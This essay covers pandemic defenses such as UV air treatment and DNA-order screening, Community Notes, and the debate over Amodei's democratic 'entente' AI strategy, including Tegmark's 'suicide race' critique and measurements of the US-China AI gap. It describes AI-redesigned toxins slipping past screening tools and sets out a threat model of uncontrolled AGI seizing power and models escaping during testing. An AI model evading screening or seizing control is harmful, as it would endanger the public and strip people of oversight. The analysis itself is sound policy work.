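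Residents had 248 respiratory infections with the lamps off and 227 with them on. The estimated infection rate was 9 percent lower with the lamps on, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 23 percent lower to 9 percent higher, so the lamps may have had no effect. A separate analysis of the trend over all 110 weeks found 12.2 percent fewer infections per week, a statistically significant drop. But the researchers added this analysis after the trial had run longer than planned, so it deserves less weight. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections. The results make a reduction that large very unlikely in this setting, but they cannot distinguish a small benefit from none.

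Buterin guessed that better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4. The trial doesn't refute this, because the bedrooms had no lamps and an infected carer could still pass on a virus there. But covering the shared areas alone took 179 devices for 380 beds.

The evidence on far-UVC is thinner. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, studied 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes, but they did not assign the homes at random. Only one home had lamps in just its common rooms, and only one other had them in the bedrooms as well, so anything unusual about either home would look like an effect of the lamps. One of the researchers works for UV Medico, which sells such lamps. The team intended the study as groundwork for a randomized trial. Nix, Meeker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness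 Invisibly (PRiVII)*, set out a plan for a randomized trial in Canadian care homes.

A French trial of ultraviolet devices has the strongest design. Its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, describes 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. All the devices run, but some contain a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, so nobody in the building can tell which kind they have. Half of the homes had working lamps in the first winter, and the other half had them in the second, which ended in April 2026.

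### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from manufacturers. Screening software compares each order with the genes of known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches. AI weakens this check because models that design proteins can rewrite a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but its shape, and perhaps its effect, stays the same.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, measured the problem and then helped to fix it. Their study appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2025. They tested four screening tools on 76,080 AI-designed variants of 72 dangerous proteins, AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports. The tools caught nearly all of the natural proteins, but one of them missed more than 75 percent of the potential toxins that AI had redesigned. After the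 developers patched their software, the tools caught an average of 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. (The first figure is for the worst tool and the second is an average over the likelier variants, so the improvement was smaller than the two numbers suggest.)

The team worked only on computers, and nobody knows how many of the variants would have been poisonous. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues followed up in the laboratory with harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Their results suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the patched software. Real attempts also seem to be extremely rare. James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience put the number of people who have tried to order malicious proteins at "close to zero", according to Science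 News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. This is reassuring, but it also means there is no record of foiled attacks to show how well screening works.

The repair was quick by the standards of public health, which was possible only because the defense is software. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began worrying about the flaw in the fall of 2023, and the team had patches in place before it published two years later. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes his hope that screening tools will get regular updates in the background, as Windows does.

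The patches have worked so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the tools short pieces of the redesigned genes. Two of the four tools reliably recognized pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better. But detection drops as designs become less like anything in nature. To catch such designs, screeners would have to predict what a sequence does, and no tool for this is ready for use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which presents a free screening system, similarly forecasts that screening may keep pandemic viruses out of most people's reach for many years, but that progress in protein design will gradually undermine it.

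Screening software works only if DNA sellers run it, and in the United States screening was voluntary until recently. A federal policy of November 5, 2026 changes this for some buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who check their customers and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

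Privately funded buyers can still buy DNA from companies that don't screen orders. Screening costs money, so companies that skip it can charge less. This helps explain why American DNA manufacturers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in signing a June 2026 open letter that asked for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). A law would make the manufacturers' competitors pay for screening too. It might also increase screening outside the United States. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening if they need it to sell to American customers.

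Older benchtop machines are a different kind of gap because the policy applies only to new ones, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the machines already in laboratories but doesn't require them to. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA security, knows of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines. They also warn that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

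### Does biology favor the attacker?

There is a good case that pandemics favor attackers over defenders. A contagious virus copies itself, so an attacker has to cause only the first few infections, while defenders may have to protect billions of people. The attacker also chooses the virus and the moment, and the defenders find out afterwards. In the earlier inequality, *k* would be enormous.

Designing vaccines faster with AI may not make them available much sooner. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of that time. Cutting the design time from two days to an hour would therefore have saved only about two days.

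Buterin's reply relies on defenses that are already running when the virus arrives. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, that half of these infections would happen in buildings with treated air, and that the treatment prevents 80 percent of those. Each person then infects 1.8 others. The epidemic still grows, but with five days between one infection and the next, it takes about eleven weeks instead of six to go from a hundred to a million cases a day. To stop it, masks and staying home would have to cut transmission by a further 45 percent, rather than the 67 percent needed without clean air.

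This is a good answer in principle, because the attacker gains nothing from choosing an unfamiliar virus, and a filter costs the same whether there are ten possible viruses or ten thousand. But the 80 percent in the example is an assumption, and the Australian trial does not support a figure close to it. Filters are cheap for one building, but treating the air where half of all infections happen would mean equipping a large share of the world's schools, offices and buses before anyone knew of an outbreak. The owners would pay, and most of the benefit would go to people who never enter their buildings. On present evidence, biology favors the attacker, though it may do so less once these places are equipped.

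AI helps with only some of the work of defending against pandemics. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that how AI can expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as how it adds to the threat. The review *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* gives examples, such as designed proteins that capture a pathogen so that a test can find it, or that stick to the surface of influenza or Covid viruses and might become treatments. These designs are useful, but somebody still has to test, manufacture and distribute the products, and AI can't shorten a trial that has to last two winters. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

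### Correcting false posts

False information also spreads from person to person. In Community Notes, volunteers write the corrections and other volunteers rate how helpful they are. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so the algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It does this by fitting a small model to all the ratings:

rating ≈ *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

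Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and *f*ₙ is the note's slant. The algorithm infers the rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without asking about politics. The last term, *i*ₙ, is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint, and X shows the note to everyone only if *i*ₙ is high.

For example, suppose *μ* and differences in generosity are zero, and each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. Raters on the +1 side all rate a note 1, and those on the other side all rate it 0. The model fits these ratings with a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.5. If 80 percent of the raters are on the +1 side, the average rating rises to 0.8, but the helpfulness stays at 0.5. A side therefore cannot get its note shown just by adding raters. The drawback is that a falsehood may never get a note if one side firmly believes it.

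*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), the most detailed study of what notes do, covers 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. For each post that ended up displaying a note, the researchers built a comparison from other posts that had been spreading in the same way. Reposts fell by about 46 percent after a note appeared, but by only 11 to 12 percent over the whole life of a post. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

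This delay may explain why other studies disagree. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared posts from before and after X expanded the feature and found no evidence that the notes reduced engagement with misleading posts. The researchers suspected that the notes appeared too late, after posts had spread fastest. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one team that first estimated a 61 percent reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement. It also cites evidence that people are more likely to delete a post once it has a note.

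AI can write notes much faster than people. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a language model as a note writer on X itself. Raters found 13 percent of its notes helpful enough to show, a higher rate than 85 percent of human writers achieved, and judged only about 1 percent unhelpful. The model did this even though it submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers have since raised the number of notes that X shows widely by 86 percent, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed a note.

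But every note still has to wait for human volunteers to rate it, and AI gives them more to read. X tries to save their time by using models to predict which notes are likely to succeed. Letting AI rate the notes as well would be faster, but the score would no longer show that people who usually disagree had agreed.

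## What is the entente strategy?

Buterin wants defenses that work no matter who is in charge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that there may be ways to counter AI-driven conquest and repression, but he thinks only people with comparably powerful AI will be able to use them. He therefore cares most about who gets powerful AI first, and he wants it to be a coalition of democracies.

Dario Amodei proposed the entente strategy in October 2024 in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is about what could go right with powerful AI, which he pictures as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected such AI to improve health almost automatically, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favor peace or democracy. He thought better surveillance and propaganda would help dictators in particular. He wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI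 arrived, both to avoid defeat and to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies. The strategy, which takes up one paragraph of the essay, was his guess at the time about how to do this.

In a footnote, Amodei credits the name and roughly the same strategy to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research organization that advises the American government. RAND does not seem to have published a paper with that title. The closest match is the Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, co-wrote. It urges the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Its summary calls for a defensive agenda, a partnership between government and companies, and "overlapping circles" of international cooperation, which sounds looser than a single bloc.

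RAND researchers have proposed strategies quite different from the entente, so it would be wrong to call it RAND's strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, and they explicitly say this is not a plan for winning the race. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six possible national strategies.

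Parts of the entente strategy were already American policy when Amodei wrote about it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration had come to see AI as a race with China and chips as the way to slow China down. Transformer names RAND and Eric Schmidt among the influences on that view. Schmidt, the former head of Google, is another of Matheny's co-authors.

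### How the plan would work

The coalition's first step is to secure its supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. This assumes that AI progress depends on equipment that a few friendly countries can keep to themselves, and that those countries will keep cooperating even though each could profit by selling to outsiders.

The coalition's companies then scale quickly, using more computing power to train more capable models. Amodei is relying on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more computing power. In June 2026 he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the trend lasted only another year or two. He also has to assume that companies can move this fast and still control what they build.

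Meanwhile, the coalition blocks or delays its rivals' access to chips and chip-making equipment. Amodei thinks this can gain a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own. The delay is useful only if powerful AI arrives within those years. Whether export controls have produced a lead is a separate question. An Anthropic post describes two scenarios for 2028, and tighter controls are part of the one in which America keeps its advantage.

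The coalition next turns its lead in AI into military superiority. Amodei illustrates this in a later essay on policy, where a country with 100 million AI geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, designing weapons, building drones, and so on. He thinks that fighting such a country from three years behind could be like sending medieval swordsmen against World War II Marines. This would require factories and armies to turn good designs into working weapons nearly as fast as the AI produced the designs.

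The strategy also depends on the other side not interfering while the coalition pulls ahead. Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would protect a country against powerful AI, which might locate its submarines or disable the satellites that warn it of an attack. He offers this as a reason for democracies to develop powerful AI first. But this creates a severe security dilemma, because the same reasoning gives China a motive to sabotage the coalition's datacenters, or do something worse, while its nuclear deterrent still works.

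Amodei calls military superiority the stick and a share in AI's benefits the carrot for countries that support the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The precedent is mixed, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. The coalition could cut off access to AI in its own datacenters more easily than it could take back a reactor. That would give it more bargaining power, but it would also make the AI riskier for other countries to depend on.

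The coalition could have very large benefits to offer. In Amodei's dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20 percent a year, which would make their economies six times as large after a decade. Yet he also writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else. If the coalition shared benefits strictly in exchange for political support, people whose rulers refused to join would go without them, and Amodei does not explain how to reconcile that with his concern for poor countries.

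As more countries join, the holdouts become isolated. Amodei hopes that they will eventually be better off giving up the competition with democracies in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a superior enemy. This assumes that their rulers care more about national prosperity than about staying in power. Amodei also wants democracies to use their lead to supply information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI that is superhumanly good at what Srđa Popović did to help topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. A dictator who accepted the bargain would be letting in a tool that could help overthrow him. And once a country had stopped competing, it could not make the coalition keep its promises.

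Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The goal is defensive in that no autocracy could conquer or sabotage a democracy. But the strategy relies on holding an offensive military advantage, and Drexler later warned against strategies that assume such an advantage.

### Aschenbrenner's harder race and softer terms

Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a similar plan, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He thought it strikingly plausible that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do practically any mental work at least as well as people, would exist by 2027. He wanted the American government to take charge of building superintelligence, with close allies taking part. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. China would give up its own superintelligence program and accept safety rules in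 return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner would both use superior force to get an agreement. Aschenbrenner is blunter, because China would have no good alternative by the time it received his offer. Amodei would first win countries over with benefits, so that only the holdouts faced the coalition's army. He also gives private companies a larger role, in cooperation with democratic governments.

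Aschenbrenner's plan demands less of the losing side than Amodei's, although it sounds harsher. His deal leaves the Chinese government in power, while Amodei wants the coalition to promote democracy, which he hopes will spread everywhere. A Chinese leader might therefore find Aschenbrenner's plan easier to sign.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also propose sharing benefits for different reasons. Aschenbrenner would offer China benefits as part of a settlement after the race is decided, to give it a reason to keep to the settlement. Amodei would share benefits to help win the race, because each country that joins the coalition leaves the remaining rivals more isolated.

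### Limits on the coalition

In the 2024 essay, Amodei wrote almost nothing about what the coalition must not do with its advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and finally AI companies.

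Much like Buterin, Amodei worries that even in a democracy, a handful of officials could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it, and notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

He thinks democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic planning because democracies may need them to defend themselves, but he wants strict oversight, possibly by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, some of which he thinks should count as crimes against humanity.

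Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and work. The goal was consistent, since Amodei still wanted to deny China chips and to outmatch autocracies militarily. But he had added the limits to the plan, and his view of the race had become more alarming. In 2024 he expected AI's ability to build better AI to matter less than people might imagine. By 2026 he feared that it could give the leader a runaway advantage, and that a coalition that fell behind might then never catch up.

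In January Amodei stated these limits mostly as general principles. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes laws. Amodei explains that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity, and that it was time to go beyond requiring companies to publish their safety procedures. He takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as his example. Independent experts would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers:

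- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI
- automated research that could accelerate the other three

The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with protections against political favoritism. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) calls this an important argument, given that it comes from the head of an AI company.

The essay also turns the January limits into specific rules. Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons at home, and a court or legal panel might control an off switch for the ones they use abroad. Anyone facing a legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's AI in that action. Another rule would stop American agencies from buying personal data in bulk and analyzing it, which is currently legal.

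Countries in the coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt similar safeguards. They would share chips, defend each other, coordinate their safety rules, and help each other deal with job losses, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. These terms are more detailed than those of 2024, when the only stated condition for membership was support for the coalition's strategy. The treatment of outsiders has changed less, and Amodei still wants to make staying out increasingly unattractive. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* compares his approach to Cold War strategy.

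### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who studies AI safety, rejected the strategy soon after Amodei first described it. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, argues as follows:

1. "Scaling quickly" means racing to build AGI.
2. If the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.
3. At that pace, developers will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it or to give it goals that suit humanity.
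4. AGI that nobody controls will probably take power from every existing government, including the one that sponsored it.
5. Both sides therefore lose as soon as either of them finishes.

He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, whose winner at least ends up better off than the loser.

Most of the argument rests on the third premise. Tegmark thought companies mostly trained language models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other components, and thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. Several commenters on the post pointed to plans or sketched their own. Tegmark replied that one of these plans contained no proofs, or even numerical limits on the risk. One commenter who agreed with much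 of the post still thought these approaches might work, so it was "not clearly a suicide race".

Tegmark's argument holds even if disaster is not certain, however. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, an AI takeover at 0, and a world where nobody builds AGI at *S*. If its rival does not build AGI, building it is worth 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of losing control of it. The government should therefore hold back too whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *S*. If *S* is 0.7, for example, it should hold back at any risk above 30 percent.

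The result changes if the rival will build AGI regardless. Suppose that winning is worth 1, living under a victorious rival is worth 0.2, and losing control of the AI is worth 0. If each side is equally likely to win a race and the winner keeps control of its AI, racing is worth 0.6 on average and staying out is worth 0.2. Racing is then the better choice unless it cuts the chance of keeping control to less than a third of what it would be without a race.

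So much depends on what China would do. Tegmark thinks it would stop for its own sake, because the Communist Party does not want to hand its power to a machine, and that Chinese leaders may already take the danger more seriously than Western ones. The commenter Akash asked what he would recommend if there were strong evidence that China was racing anyway. Tegmark answered that each country would hold back out of self-interest once its leaders understood the payoffs. That doesn't answer the question, because leaders may misunderstand the payoffs or judge the risk to be lower than he does.

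### Tools in place of AGI

Tegmark would go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use to achieve particular goals. He thinks it can deliver nearly everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer cars. Each country would set safety standards, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and companies would have to prove that their products met them. He notes that regulators require jet engines to have a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. AGI would need a comparable guarantee, and because it is so dangerous, the rules would cover developing it as well as selling it.

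Tegmark's idea of a tool sounds like Drexler's AI services, but Drexler defined a service by its bounded task, while Tegmark requires only that people can control the system. Gordon, another commenter, complained that even an independent agent would count as a tool if somebody could control it, and that the proposal therefore amounted to "build AI safely". Others asked where existing products would fit. Nobody could give a numerical guarantee for the best language models of 2024, so a strict standard might have banned them. Tamsin warned that a well-behaved assistant might write the code for a dangerous AI if asked. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would have to forbid completely unrestricted assistants.

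Enforcement might be harder still. One commenter expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware to make AGI possible in small private datacenters, and then on home computers, within about ten years. Governments would then have to monitor ever smaller machines. Tegmark's plan also involves some coercion, because he expects the United States and China, once both have adopted standards, to join in "strong-arming" the rest of the world into doing the same. Countries that had no part in writing the rules would be in much the same position as those outside the entente.

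### A lead that buys time

Amodei's best reply to Tegmark is in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He concedes that building AI carefully is in tension with staying ahead of autocracies. But he thinks stopping, or even slowing substantially, is impossible because the recipe for powerful AI is simple, the rewards are enormous, and no one has a way to enforce a halt. If every company in the democracies stopped, he writes, authoritarian countries would keep going.

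Denying chips to autocracies gives democracies a few years' buffer, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Laws would restrain the race among their own companies. If the entente worked, democracies could slow down without losing their lead, which would remove much of the pressure to race that Tegmark fears. Amodei also thinks there is now a good chance that research on steering AI will succeed in time.

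This is a serious answer to the second premise, because a race with one clear leader is less frantic than a close one. But the coalition cannot spend the same year twice. If it needs something like a three-year lead for overwhelming military superiority, and chip controls can gain only a few years, there may be little left over for caution. The buffer also protects nobody if American companies use it to race each other. In January Amodei admitted that politicians in the United States had largely rejected even the modest regulation and chip controls that Anthropic wanted. (By September 2026 he was himself calling for a slowdown.)

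Amodei's June essay brings him closer to Tegmark. Both want compulsory safety testing, cite the FAA, and would let the government keep a dangerous model off the market. But under Tegmark's rules, a company must show that it can control AGI before building it, whereas under Amodei's, it may build the model first, and the government may then block its release if testers find an unacceptable risk. Blocking release would not help if the model had already escaped during training or testing, or if the company used it only internally. Amodei acknowledges that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

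### Which countries count as the good side?

Some critics object to the coalition itself. A writer in the magazine Current Affairs finds it "shockingly simplistic" to divide the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. They point out that Amodei wants to give powerful AI to the American military when the president has just invaded one country and is trying to starve another into submission.

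Commenters on Tegmark's post raised similar doubts. One, from neither the United States nor China, asked whether anyone had made the case that the Americans were the good guys. Another noted that people who live far from both countries are more likely to be bombed by the United States than by China. A defender of the American side replied that voters can influence how a democracy uses AI and that sharing its benefits would be a cheap way to make friends, but questioned whether the United States would remain a true democracy.

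Amodei's case for democracies is that their courts, elections and constitutions can restrain the people in charge. He does not claim that democracies behave well abroad, and he ranks those with advanced AI as a greater danger than most autocracies, so his position is less crude than Current Affairs suggests. Those restraints are a good reason for an American to prefer an American lead, but they mean less to someone in a country that the United States might attack, who cannot vote in US elections and has little protection from US courts.

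The June essay partly meets the objection by opening the coalition to countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they accept its standards. Membership would then depend on what a government does and not only on what kind of government it is. But the United States would have to meet the same standards, and Amodei names no one who could enforce them against it. A coalition could expel a small country that used AI to repress its people, but it could hardly expel the United States, whose companies design the chips and train the models that make membership worth having. The American government can also cut off those benefits by itself. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department required Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

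## Can a coalition of democracies get a lead and keep it?

The entente strategy depends on democracies being ahead of China in AI and staying ahead long enough to use the advantage. In late 2026 American companies still made the most capable models, but the best Chinese ones were only about four to seven months behind. That lead may be long enough to fix a lot of software, but it is much shorter than the three-year gap Amodei used to illustrate overwhelming military superiority.

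### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between 2023 and late 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In early 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so this comparison is similar to the first, though not quite the same.

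Estimates of the American lead in months depend on how one treats the time between releases. The blogger scaling01 describes three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American developers release a model scoring 148 in January and another scoring 154 in May, and a Chinese developer releases one scoring 150 in September. The gap is four months if counted from the first American model to beat the Chinese one, and eight if counted from the last American model that the Chinese one beats. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the American scores, which here gives a gap of nearly seven months.

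A small difference between two high test scores can mean a large difference in reliability. A model that gets 97 percent of a test right makes half as many mistakes as one that gets 94 percent. Headlines often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily.

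The choice of test can matter even more. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that when the Beijing company Moonshot introduced its model Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the part of a program that users see). That ranking came from Arena, where people vote for the result they prefer. But British and American government testers also measured how far Kimi K3 could get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

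Hacking tests are the most relevant to a defense-first strategy because they measure what defenders have to prepare for. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older American ones. The tests included 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into completely. The Chinese models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

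AISI found in December that the gap had broadly held. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Moonshot model from October did about as well on three new networks as an Anthropic model from June. This is probably the best single measurement of the gap for late 2026, although the networks are still simulations.

Other tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro gave more mixed results. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) cites one index on which it matched an American model within 93 days, and another on which it scored about a fifth lower than the best closed models. All of these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the American lead is longer than these comparisons show.

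### What a few months are worth

The same lead in months is worth more when AI is improving faster. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

A lead of 7.2 months is therefore two doublings, so the leader's AI can do tasks four times as long as the follower's. In general, a lead of *L* months lets the leader's AI do tasks 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long, which is about 2.2 times for a four-month lead and 3.8 times for a seven-month lead. When the doubling time was seven months, a lead of 7.2 months meant tasks only about twice as long.

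The same arithmetic supports Amodei's argument a little. At the older rate, a three-year lead was about five doublings, or a factor of 35. At the newer rate, about a year and a half gives the same factor, but that is still far longer than American companies' lead.

A fourfold lead in task length also doesn't make a country four times as powerful. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers as well as good software. The United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has more AI at work in its factories and vehicles. He would judge any lead by what it lets one side do to the other and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

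A lead might also grow by itself if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

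This acceleration doesn't automatically lengthen the lead in months. If Chinese developers go through the same acceleration four months later, they stay four months behind, but those four months represent a bigger difference in ability. The lead gets longer only if the leader can do more with its AI researchers than the follower can, for instance because it has more chips to run them on. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that a shortage of computing power has not held the research back so far but thinks it still could. If it does, having more chips will matter more than it does now.

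For a defense-first strategy, the condition is:

lead > time to build the defense + time to deploy it

The usable lead starts when defenders get the AI, not when its developer finishes training it. Suppose the AI finds a serious flaw in a widely used program, the program's developers need a month to fix it, and hospitals and power companies take another five months to install the fix. A seven-month lead would be just enough, but a four-month lead would leave many hospitals and power companies exposed. Microsoft's team took up to two years to patch DNA screening software, which is much too long. Treating the air in the world's schools and offices would take longer than any lead anyone has measured. The lead is therefore long enough for the quickest software repairs but too short for most defenses that aren't software.

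### Chips, copies and downloads

The coalition mainly uses export controls to lengthen its lead. The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent computing power in other countries without importing chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, targets this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

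Early signs suggest that the rule will slow Chinese AI developers. In late November, EconoTimes reported that GLM-5.5, which observers had expected that month, might not appear until 2027. Moonshot's major releases could come a year or more apart instead of six months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap could reach nine months. But these forecasts were made within days of the rule taking effect, and some relied on unnamed sources. The first real test will be whether Chinese models fall further behind in 2027.

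The evidence on the older controls is mixed. Smugglers evidently found ways around them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade records from April 2024 to June 2025 in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, in line with the price of AI servers. If the whole difference was smuggled, it amounted to between 21,000 and 40,000 servers. Epoch AI's researchers say the figures fit smuggling but don't prove it.

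The gap also narrowed while the controls were in force, which might mean that the controls failed or that the gap would have narrowed faster without them. Chinese developers adapted by getting more out of the chips they had, and DW describes their approach as building open models on technology that is "good enough". Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading developers while China has dozens of strong ones, so a delay at one company may not delay China much.

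Six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Stewart. They would have trouble matching American spending even if they could buy any chip they wanted, so export controls don't fully explain why China is behind. The most defensible conclusion is that the controls have delayed Chinese developers, probably by months rather than years, and that nobody has separated their effect from that of other causes.

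Falling prices also limit what the controls can do. Stewart reports that the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from AI has dropped by about 47 percent every three months, which brings it below a quarter of its starting level in seven months. A country short of chips may reach a given capability late, but once it does, it can soon afford to use that capability widely.

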